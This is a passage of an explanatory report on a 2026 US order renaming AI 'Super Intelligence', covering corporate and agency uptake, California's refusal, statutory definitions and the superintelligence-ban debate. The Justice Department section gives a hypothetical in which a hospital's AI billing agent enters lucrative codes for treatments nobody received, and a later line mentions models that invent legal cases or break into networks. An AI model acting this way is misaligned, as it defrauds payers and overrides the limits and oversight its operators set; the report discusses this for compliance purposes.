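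Zuckerberg's case is the hardest to classify, because "superintelligence" and "Super Intelligence" sound the same. In 문's account, he said on the call that the goal was to bring personalized SI to everyone. But Meta probably did not borrow this from Trump. In its press release on the same results, Meta (2026) quotes him on progress "toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone", with the word in lower case and unbroken. He had published an open letter called "Personal Superintelligence" in July 2025. Unless he actually pronounced the letters "S" and "I", he was most likely repeating his own slogan, and the Korean article abbreviated it. (문 also puts Meta's call on the same day as Tesla's, which may be a slip, since Meta normally reports in the last week of October.)

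Meta's use of the word is unrelated to the order. Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs three weeks before Trump first complained in public about the word "artificial". Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a year before that, and they said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Both companies use the word for something they hope to build.

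Microsoft had earlier used "superintelligence" for a future kind of AI, in Mustafa Suleyman's program of "humanist superintelligence". In his essay of 10 October, Nadella instead used the phrase for the technology as a whole, as the order does. He also called for an "emergency brake" with which authorized people could stop a model in the middle of a task. Heer (2026), in *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies*, found that the essay used "super intelligence" four times, otherwise called the technology simply "intelligence", and never used the word "artificial". In *SIgh* (2026), Siegler adds that one of the four mentions was in the title and that the post ran to about 500 words without using "AI".

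### Companies that kept saying "AI"

According to 문, Microsoft kept "AI" in its quarterly results, although Nadella wrote in his letter to shareholders that the company was entering the SI era. Amazon and Alphabet also kept "AI" in their quarterly results.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, no longer runs the company and spoke to Fox News for himself. He now leads an AI company called Project Prometheus.

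It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic took up the name. Pearl (2026), in *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'*, checked the public statements of several chief executives up to 12 October. He found no case of OpenAI's Sam Altman using the new name, and Altman wrote "AI" in a post on 6 October. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said nothing in public since before the White House event, so Pearl gave him a question mark. These findings are reasonable for the first two weeks, but they don't cover what either man said later.

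Pearl also reports that Trump later presented the accord of 29 September as an acknowledgement that the signatories would use the name. The companies did not act as if they had promised this. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, but Alphabet still used "AI" with its investors a month later. OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed a week before Altman's post.

### Why some of them changed

The executives mostly said that the new name was better. Huang made the most developed argument, part of it before the order. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he said that superintelligence had already arrived in some narrow fields. *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”* (龙, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, reports that his example was a self-driving car. He said he needed it only to drive, not to make him an omelet, and that it was superintelligent at driving because it had a tenth as many accidents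 as people. He said the same of protein synthesis and of virtual screening, the use of software to search for promising drugs. On 14 October, according to Hendrix, he defended both the name and Trump's reasons for it on Bloomberg.

So Huang, who ran Nvidia until mid-November, probably believes that the word fits some systems. But that is no reason to rename the weaker ones, and it doesn't explain why he switched within days after years of saying "AI". Benioff and Musk gave even less explanation. Benioff's "era of Super Intelligence" repeats the title of the order almost word for word, and Musk said only that SI was better.

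A second explanation is that the term "AI" has become bad for business. Bezos came close to saying so when he told Fox News, "I do like SI, because 'artificial' is not a very flattering thing," and compared it to artificial sweeteners and flavorings, which he said nobody wants. Lawler reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared that public hostility to AI and data centers would hold the technology back. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for data centers, had begun to call them "super intelligence factories".

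Public hostility to AI may explain why the executives liked the new name, but not the timing, since Americans were worried about AI well before September 2026. A company that wanted to avoid the term "AI" could have dropped it at any time, and would presumably have started with products for the general public. The clearest changes were instead to a platform for businesses, a segment in a financial report and an essay about safety policy.

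The remaining explanation is that the companies wanted to please Trump or feared angering him. The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) calls the two letters a "loyalty test". Siegler argues at more length that the executives have little choice, because a president who takes offense can hurt their companies and shareholders. His example is Tim Cook of Apple, who had courted Trump for years but skipped a foreign trip Trump wanted him to join. Trump soon publicly complained of "a little problem with Tim Cook", and Cook later brought a golden gift to the Oval Office.

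Siegler also notes that Musk praised the new name just before Trump gave him a national medal. The timing is weak evidence, since officials usually settle such awards well in advance. Nvidia has more obvious reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which decides where the company may export its most advanced chips. Trump and Huang were already allies. Trump phoned in during Huang's appearance at the All-In Summit to call fears about AI a hoax, and Huang praised his courage afterward.

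Siegler's claim that the companies had little choice is too strong. If using "SI" was a strict loyalty test, Amazon and Alphabet failed it in front of their investors, and both have as much to lose as Salesforce. The companies seem to have had room to decide how prominently to use the name.

Representatives of AI companies would not discuss the name with Lawler on the record, but some said anonymously that their companies generally supported it and planned to say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government. Others did not expect it to spread beyond those settings. One compared it to the Gulf of America, a name that many oil executives, though not all, adopted in public and inside their companies.

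## How federal agencies, California and Congress responded

The day after Trump's speech to the United Nations, *Super Intelligence Has Arrived!* (Cowing, 2026) asked when NASA and the rest of the government would have to start changing their websites. Trump's executive order, signed six days later, required agencies to use the new name but set no date for the switch. By early December 2026, federal officials mostly used the new name, though many of their web pages still contained the old one. California had told its agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Congress had not changed the law.

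### The first agencies to switch

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was among the first to respond. By 2 October, three days after the order, it had posted a notice that it "is working to update its communications" to include the new term, according to Wiley's lawyers. NIST has more to change than most agencies because it writes voluntary AI standards. The order does not affect existing technical documents, so NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that companies in many countries follow, keeps its title. The order would call for "SI" on the cover of a new edition, even though most foreign readers would be looking for "AI".

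The new term appeared in new texts sooner than on existing web pages. On 4 October the White House published a statement on the Kyoto Vision, an international declaration about science. Inside the Suits counted seven uses of "super intelligence" or "SI" in the statement and none of "AI". A day later, the menu on the White House website still read "Lead the World in AI".

The State Department moved in two steps, with one bureau's email in September and a cable to the whole department four weeks later.

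### The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon made the most visible change, announcing on 13 November that its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supplies the armed forces with AI tools, had become the Super Intelligence Office. The office also got a logo, new accounts on LinkedIn and X, and the address SI.mil in place of AI.mil, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

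The Pentagon also dropped "Digital" from the office's name, which would have been "Chief Digital and Super Intelligence Office" if it had followed the order word for word. The new name describes less of the office's work than the old one did, because the office still supports the War Data Platform. It also runs the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow a battle. The title "Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer" remains in defense acts passed by Congress.

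Cameron Stanley, who oversees the office, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." That progress came before the new name, as use of Maven had been surging across the military all year and Pentagon leaders had already directed that it become a formal program with its own place in the budget. According to the announcement, existing programs, requests to industry and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".

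By 24 November the website's leadership page listed only Stanley and a deputy, Andy Mapes, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Earlier versions had named other officials. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven program and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven.

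The order did not call for removing those names. The staff turnover may explain their removal, or whoever redesigned the site may have left them out by accident. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, accepted that reorganizing is normal but said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". He is right, because companies, soldiers and members of Congress need to know who answers for software that helps plan military operations, and that matters more to them than the office's name.

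### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department's task force

Trump had talked about appointing an "AI Czar" to run an "AI Force" before he settled on the new name, as Cowing noted in September. He announced the group on Truth Social on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force.

Accounts of the Super Intelligence Force's membership differ a little. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) puts Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Inside the Suits lists three other leaders alongside Clayton: the Pentagon's top research official, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring. Both accounts can be true if Clayton heads a leading group of four and Vance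 and Bessent are ordinary members. By the evening of 5 October, the White House had not posted an order or memorandum that would settle the matter.

A president can make officials work together without an act of Congress, but a social media post gives the group no legal powers beyond those its members already have. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could already sue companies for deceiving consumers.

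The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in early November. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). According to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's Force.

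The two bodies are therefore separate, although their names are almost the same and some reporters also call the Force a task force. Giella confuses them when she attributes the compliance guidance of 3 December to Clayton's Force. The Department of Justice (2026) issued that guidance in coordination with its own task force, co-chaired by Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general.

### What the Justice Department told companies

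The Justice Department's guidance is a nine-page memo on how prosecutors will judge a company's efforts to keep its AI within the law. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department does not want to be a "general regulator" of AI and that the memo "creates no new legal obligations".

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group lets an AI agent prepare its bills to Medicare, the federal health program for older people. The agent finds that certain billing codes bring in more money and starts entering them for treatments nobody received. Under the memo, this unplanned behavior does not by itself make the hospital group criminally liable. Prosecutors would ask whether managers took part in the false billing or deliberately ignored it. They would also ask what the group had authorized the agent to do, which tools it used to track the agent's work, and how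 managers learned of problems.

Under the memo, the hospital group could not defend itself just by showing that it had told the agent to "follow the law". But if its staff noticed the false bills within a week, corrected them and reported them, prosecutors could give the group credit for a working compliance program, even though the program had failed to prevent the fraud.

In the memo, the department also cites the voluntary accord that six technology executives signed on the day of Trump's order, and it expects companies to have the kind of rigorous internal controls the accord describes. The memo gives the accord a little practical weight because prosecutors may now ask companies about those controls, including companies that never signed it.

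The new name makes it harder to tell whom the guidance is for. In its announcement, the Department of Justice addresses companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI" and never uses the term "AI". Under the order's definition, that includes almost any business, but a manager who knows only the industry's meaning of "SI" might ignore the guidance. When Smalley quoted the memo, she added "artificial intelligence" in brackets after "SI" so her readers would understand.

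### Pages that use both names

Giella reported on 6 December that federal officials were "mostly compliant" with the renaming, but that some of the largest departments used both names in memos and explainers on their websites.

One of her examples is the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI. The page introduces it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. Another is the Energy Department's announcement of Genesis Mission research awards meant to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Half of the 12 Office of Science projects it lists have "AI" in their names.

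| Agency | New name | Old name |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Statement of 4 October; website menu by 29 October | One "AI.Gov" link still in the menu on 29 October |
| NIST | Notice by 2 October that it was updating its communications | Titles of technical documents issued before the order |
| Defense | Super Intelligence Office and SI.mil, from November | Title of the office's chief in defense acts |
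| State | Opening description of Pax Silica | Four uses of "AI" lower on the same page |
| Energy | Announcement of the Genesis Mission awards | Half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed |
| Justice | Announcement of 3 December | None in the announcement |

None of these examples clearly breaches the order. Inside the Suits points out that agencies have no deadline for switching, so a page that still uses "AI" is evidence of "speed and not of obedience". The argument is strong for a page like Pax Silica, which someone seems to have started updating from the top but didn't finish.

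The lack of a deadline is a weaker excuse for something an agency writes from scratch in December, because there is no old text to convert. The Energy Department has a different defense, which is that the old term appears in the names of research projects. Scientists use those names in proposals, papers and software, so changing them would be a nuisance for little benefit. For example, AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, would become SXIS with the new term.

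An official who ignored the order in a new press release would be violating it. The official's main risk would be annoying a superior, since presidents normally include a clause in their orders that prevents outsiders from suing to enforce them.

### "The enemy"

Trump was much less patient on Truth Social than in his order. On 8 October he wrote there that the White House considered anyone who used "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the "highly accepted new and more accurate term" to be "THE ENEMY!" He did not elaborate in the post, according to De La Garza (2026) in *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*.

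"Highly accepted" was a stretch, given that only 9% of the people YouGov had asked in late September preferred the new name. The White House hadn't fully accepted it either. On the day of the post, it was still using "AI" itself, as Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"*

The post had no legal force. Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, explains that the order binds only agencies and that courts limit how far a president can pressure the press and companies. The Supreme Court restated that limit in 2024, when it held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech. Trump may insult a newspaper that prints "AI" but may not threaten to investigate it for doing so. It is harder to tell whether he has crossed from criticism into coercion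 when he says nothing specific and companies guess what might displease him.

In a post on 27 October, Trump asked when The Wall Street Journal would switch to "SI" and promised that "in short order" the administration would be "officially BANNING" the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else". Inside the Suits observes that his order already required agencies to stop using the term, so he was promising a further step without specifying it. A ban on "everything else" could not cover the Journal, because the First Amendment protects its choice of words.

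Trump sounded more relaxed in an interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes* that aired on 8 November. He said that China's president, Xi Jinping, was "all in to SI, as I call it". The interviewer said "AI" throughout. Trump added that he didn't mind guardrails on the technology as long as they did not put the United States far behind.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was stricter on 13 November, the day the Pentagon renamed its office. During a briefing on the White House lawn about that day's nationwide grounding of flights, he reminded a reporter that "we call it 'SI' around here". Several people on social media found the correction absurd. One wrote that Mullin was more worried about Trump barking at him than about the grounded flights. Hendrix thought Mullin "almost seemed to be joking".

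Mullin's correction took a few seconds and probably delayed nothing, but the order did not require it, since Trump has no authority over the words in a reporter's question. Under the order, the executive branch must not "acknowledge" the old term. Correcting the term acknowledged it, so Mullin would have followed the order more closely by just answering the question.

### California keeps "artificial intelligence"

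California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-10-26 on 30 September, the day after Trump signed his. It directs state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" and, in a passage quoted by Giella, to do so "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government".

A California governor's orders normally bind the departments that answer to the governor, such as those for technology and motor vehicles. The legislature, the courts and separately elected officials such as the attorney general make their own decisions. Companies and residents can use whichever term they like, as they can under Trump's order.

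Newsom had a practical reason to keep the term "artificial intelligence", which appears in state law. California has had its own statutory definition since 2025. It covers systems with explicit or implicit objectives, so it is closer to the OECD's revised wording than to the federal definition. In 2025 Newsom also signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. State officials enforcing that law would confuse people if they wrote to companies about "SI".

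Trump's order governs only the wording used by the federal executive branch, so states have nothing to disobey, even though the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Even Congress could not simply order state agencies to adopt the name. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs carry out background checks on gun buyers, because the federal government may not force state officers to run its programs. Telling state officers which words to use in their own documents would raise the same objection.

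Congress can influence states indirectly by attaching conditions to federal money, but the conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. A condition about vocabulary would be an odd use of that power, though a California agency applying for a federal grant with "SI" in its title will presumably have to use the term in its application.

Giella describes Newsom's order as directly contradicting Trump's. The orders require different terms, but they apply to different people, so no official has to obey both. An agreement between a federal agency and a California agency, however, would need to use both terms or explain that they mean the same thing.

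Newsom's order also changed very little in practice, because state agencies already used the term "artificial intelligence" and the federal government could not stop them. The order was mainly a public refusal to use the new name, though it does protect state employees who might otherwise be unsure which name to use.

### The definition due on 28 November

Trump's order gave Michael Kratsios until 28 November to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. By 6 December no proposal had become public, and there was no sign of a bill based on one.

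Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order has him submit the proposal to the president, who can keep it private, revise it or reject it. If Trump supports it, a member of Congress still has to introduce it as a bill, because neither Kratsios nor Trump can do that. The silence does show that the old definition was still the only one in force, and Giella was still citing it eight days after the deadline.

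The timing was also poor. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the next one begins on 3 January 2027, so a bill introduced in early December would have had about a month to pass both chambers. Its most likely route would have been as part of a larger bill that had to pass, which is how the present definition became law in the annual defense bill.

The prospects looked worse in the new Congress because Democrats had won control of it in the November elections. On Tuesday 1 December, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on X that "starting next year, Congress will not call artificial intelligence by the term SI". He made one exception for a frontier language model that has reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence".

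Lieu called this a guarantee, but one member cannot guarantee what Congress will do. Republicans who want to please Trump can use "Super Intelligence" in their speeches and bills. Lieu's prediction is still fairly safe for laws, because changing the name would take a majority in each chamber, and the current name stays if Congress does not act. Members who want to amend an existing AI law also have to refer to it using its existing wording.

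Lieu's exception would reserve "super intelligence" for unusually capable systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used the term that way when they proposed a ban on superintelligence in September. They also proposed a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### What an amendment would change

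Vincent notes that, until Congress acts, the new terminology does not change existing federal rules on AI. An amendment could change the name, the definition or both.

Changing only the name takes more than replacing two words. Suppose Congress put "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3), where the definition is, and left the rest of the chapter alone. The other sections would still provide for research on artificial intelligence and a committee to advise on it, but the law would no longer define the term they use. A careful drafter would add a sentence like this one, which is invented but follows a common pattern:

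> Any reference in a law of the United States to "artificial intelligence" shall be deemed to be a reference to "Super Intelligence".

Congress uses clauses like this when it renames a post office or an agency. Existing laws would still cover the same systems. The clause would also apply to the 2018 defense act, which has its own definition of artificial intelligence, so "Super Intelligence" would have two definitions that don't quite match.

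Changing the definition itself is riskier because other laws may borrow it. The Supreme Court explained in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019) that when a law refers to a specific section of another law, courts usually apply that section as it stood when Congress made the reference, without later amendments.

Suppose a 2022 law funds research on "artificial intelligence, as defined in section 9401(3)", and in 2027 Congress amends that section to include systems that choose their own goals. A court would probably still apply the 2022 definition to the research money, so a laboratory studying such a system might qualify under one law but not under another that cites the same section. Congress can avoid this by also amending each law that uses the definition, and Wiley's lawyers note that the process Trump started includes a review of such "conforming amendments".

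A narrower definition could take work away from agencies. Congress has told NIST to support voluntary standards for artificial intelligence, a term that now covers a bank's fraud filter and a hospital's diagnostic software. If the law replaced that term with "Super Intelligence" and limited it to systems that surpass people, NIST would lose its mandate to support standards for nearly all the AI that banks and hospitals use.

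## Is the name accurate, and does it blur the debate about superintelligence?

Congress could make the name "Super Intelligence" accurate by reserving it for very capable systems. Under the definition now in force, the name fits what a few systems can do in a few fields and exaggerates the rest. Exaggerated names are usually harmless, but "superintelligence" already had another meaning, and some of the people who use the word in that older sense want Congress to ban what it describes.

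### The case for "super"

Trump made his best case for the name in the order itself, in a passage that Giella quotes. He wrote that the best current systems go well beyond copying parts of human thought and help Americans do what was previously impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field. He concluded that they increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

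Several results from autumn 2026 support him, at least for frontier systems. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle around, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later. OpenAI (2026) published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was settled in November, also with the help of AI.

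Also in October, a proof by an internal Anthropic model overturned an assumption on which computer scientists had built many other results. The problem is to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. The known methods took roughly n² steps, and many experts had assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), lowering the exponent to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps in theory, so it has no practical use yet.

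In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers at first counted as wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that superintelligence had already arrived in some narrow fields, and these results make that claim plausible for parts of mathematics and physics. In Giella's article, Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defended the name more broadly. He said the industry was moving from specialized algorithms toward more versatile systems, and that the new term "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already under way. Zidkia sells AI and so benefits from a flattering name, but his argument has some merit. A name that compares a new technology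 with an old one, as "horseless carriage" did for cars, can become a poor description as the technology improves.

### Fields where people still do better

Zidkia's own definition of superintelligence weakens his defense of the name. He defines it as "intelligence that surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field" and calls it the next stage of AI. By that definition, Trump has named today's technology after something that has not arrived. Terrill (2026), in the Military Times article *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term "more aspirational than accurate", a description that also fits Zidkia's argument. Tech Times UK objects that superintelligence is more than another name for today's AI, and Croxton made the same point in Defense One by calling it a term of art.

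The standard is hard to meet because it covers almost every field, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. A system that proves ever harder theorems gets no closer to meeting Zidkia's definition if people still beat it at many other kinds of intellectual work.

Many such gaps remained late in 2026. Huang's own example was the self-driving car, and Waymo's safety record partly supports him. A Waymo analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But the cars have also made mistakes that most learner drivers would avoid. On 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo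 says nobody was hurt.

Language models are also much worse at controlling bodies than at proving theorems. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a study by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave them ten tasks to do with a simulated robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Defenders of the name could reply that moving a robot's limbs isn't intellectual work, and Bostrom's definition does concern the intellect.

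That reply does not work for software, which is one of AI's strongest fields. METR, which tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. The longest tasks that public models complete half the time would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

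Even in mathematics, leading researchers dispute the significance of AI's success. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most famous prize in mathematics, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but argues that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Mathematicians have long valued proofs for the ideas in them, so a defender of the name "Super Intelligence" would be a little unfair to reply that the medalists changed the standard once machines had met the old one. Still, AI is ahead by the ordinary test of who can solve the problem.

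Forecasts are more telling than any of these examples because the forecasters don't think superintelligence has arrived. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That ability is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave about a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence.

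This objection may not last. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, "super" could be accurate for the best systems within about a year, though it would still be wrong for the spam filters and other simple systems that the order covers. The federal government would then need a separate word for the new systems and would not have one.

Representative Ted Lieu's rule avoids this by reserving the name for frontier language models at or near superintelligence, which ties it to ability. Someone would still have to decide what counts as near, which is not easy when a model can prove the local smoothing conjecture but needs supervision to change a program.

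### "Artificial" describes an origin

Trump's complaint about the old name is separate from the question of whether "super" is accurate. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on 4 December, according to Giella. Lawler reports that he described "artificial" as "a fake word" on the day he signed the order.

In both remarks Trump treats "artificial" as the opposite of real ability. The word can mean "imitation," as in artificial leather, which isn't leather. It can also mean "made by people," as in an artificial lake, which holds real water, or an artificial heart, which pumps blood. John McCarthy, who chose the name "artificial intelligence," understood it in the second sense.

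Something can therefore be artificial, super, or both. A spam filter is only artificial, and a great mathematician is arguably super without being artificial. The system that found OpenAI's proof was artificial and, in that field, super. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who or what found it, so this one refutes the claim that machine intelligence is fake, but it gives no reason to deny that people built the machine.

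Dropping "artificial" also removes a reminder of the artifice that Litt wants people to notice. That reminder is most useful when a model invents a legal case or breaks into a corporate network, because a company chose how to train and sell the model.

### Two calls for a ban, read twice

The exaggeration matters most in debates about superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

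In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a "national emergency", Giella reports. He called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence to "control this exploding and dangerous technology". He and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed such a ban in September.

The scope of a ban on superintelligence depends on which meaning a reader has in mind.

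| System | Ban in the older sense | Ban in the order's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns from users' mail | Allowed | Banned |
| Program that beats doctors at diagnosis and can do nothing else | Allowed | Banned |
| Today's frontier language models | Allowed on most readings | Banned |
| Future system that beats the best people in nearly every field, with goals that people set | Banned | Banned |
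| The same system, if it sets its own goals | Banned | Perhaps allowed |

If "superintelligence" is read in its older sense, the 2025 statement would affect only the few companies that can afford to build the most powerful models. A bank could go on improving its fraud filter, and OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6.2 Astra. The signers left lawmakers to decide where development should stop, which would be hard because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

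If the term is read in the order's sense, the same statement would stop a bank from developing a new fraud filter until scientists agreed that fraud filters were safe and the public strongly supported them. The bank could perhaps keep its existing filter, since the signers object to development, but criminals would learn to get around it. The ban might also miss a superhuman system that chose its own goals (the last row of the table), because the statutory definition requires "human-defined objectives". Many of the signers fear that kind of system most.

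Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In the older sense of the word, these are separate demands, because superintelligence is a more powerful kind of AI that may come later. In the order's sense, the ban would already cover all AI, so the pause would add nothing. A careful reader can therefore tell that he intends the older sense. The 2025 statement contains a similar clue, since its introduction praises innovative AI tools and contrasts them with superintelligence.

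But not everyone reads carefully, and some people gain from the confusion. An opponent could tell voters that Sanders wants to ban "SI", the name the White House gives to a competition for schoolchildren and to a program for scientific research. That would be true by the order's definition but would badly misrepresent what he wants. Someone on the other side could argue, just as misleadingly, that Congress must ban superintelligence at once because the president has officially announced that it exists.

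The difference in spelling between "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" does little to prevent confusion, and nothing in speech. The summary above Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, already gives the order's new term as "superintelligence", in one word. Giella explains the difference, but her headline refers to a "superintelligence rebrand".

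The ambiguity also affects arguments for going faster. In a talk about America.gov that Hendrix quotes, Trump said, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. Hendrix connects the remark with Trump's wish to dominate, which may fully explain it. In the older sense of the term, though, the remark is a serious claim about strategy, because the first country to build a superintelligence might get a lead that nobody could close. In the order's sense, which includes spam filters and chess programs, the claim is false, because no country has lost as a result of another having better ones.

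The difference matters for policy, for example on chip exports. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* discusses an argument that the right policy depends on whether AI will "accelerate toward superintelligence" or level off for a long time. According to this argument, if superintelligence is achievable, rivals would find it hard to copy quickly, and with China racing at full speed, the United States should tighten its controls at every layer of the chip supply chain. If it isn't close, there is a better case for selling more chips abroad. An official who said that Super Intelligence was already here, in the order's sense, could easily appear to have settled which case applies without having addressed it.

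### What a definition can fix

A law can define its own terms, so Sanders's bill does not have to depend on what Trump calls AI. A drafter could write something like this:

> In this Act, "superintelligence" means an artificial intelligence system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. It does not have the meaning given to "Super Intelligence" in Executive Order 14434.

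Courts can keep two kinds of superintelligence apart because they follow statutory definitions, even odd ones. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that judges must follow a statute's explicit definition even when it differs from the word's ordinary meaning. In 2022 a California appeals court ruled that the state could protect bumblebees as "fish" because its legal definition of fish includes invertebrates.

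But the Supreme Court has sometimes let the ordinary meaning of a term limit its legal definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used a law against chemical weapons to charge a woman who had put toxic chemicals on a rival's mailbox and door handles. The law's definition seemed broad enough to cover what she did, but the court ruled for her, partly because hardly anyone would call her chemicals a chemical weapon. If a ban on superintelligence defined the term unclearly, the word's ordinary meaning could similarly keep the ban narrow. That safeguard would weaken if people got used to calling all AI "super intelligence".

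The two meanings do not currently conflict in federal law because the order, according to the summary above Dickey's analysis, leaves existing legal definitions unchanged. They could conflict if Congress adopted Trump's name and later passed Sanders's ban. Definitions in the U.S. Code usually appear in lower case, so the terms might differ only by a space, with "super intelligence" in one law meaning nearly all AI and "superintelligence" in another meaning systems that don't exist yet.

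A legal definition also doesn't help the public debate before a law passes. The 2025 statement is a petition, and most people who hear about it will never read its introduction. Voters will hear about Sanders's ban mainly from speeches, headlines and poll questions. The signers and Sanders could avoid most of the confusion by describing what they want to ban, for instance "AI that outperforms the best people at nearly everything". The phrase is clumsy, and they would have to give up a word their side has spent years explaining.

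### Whether the name could draw attention to the risk

The new name could also help the people who worry about superintelligence. Trump has made the word far more familiar, and anyone who looks it up will soon find I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the warnings that followed. Tech Times UK and Giella have already explained the older meaning to general readers, many of whom presumably wanted only to know what Trump had done. In the same article, Giella also reported that Meta's Alexandr Wang thinks superintelligence is coming soon and has urged leaders not to hand society over to AI.

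Officials may also find it harder to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction when the president has declared its era open.

The danger is that someone who hears for a year that "SI" sorts mail and helps with homework could reasonably conclude that superintelligence has arrived and is mostly harmless. Wang's warning that it is coming soon would then make no sense to them.

There is no good evidence yet about which effect is stronger. Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) links the surge to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could cause human extinction. The name probably does most to publicize the risk while it is still news and journalists feel they have to explain it. If the federal government keeps using the name for ordinary software, journalists will explain it less often and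 confusion will become more common.
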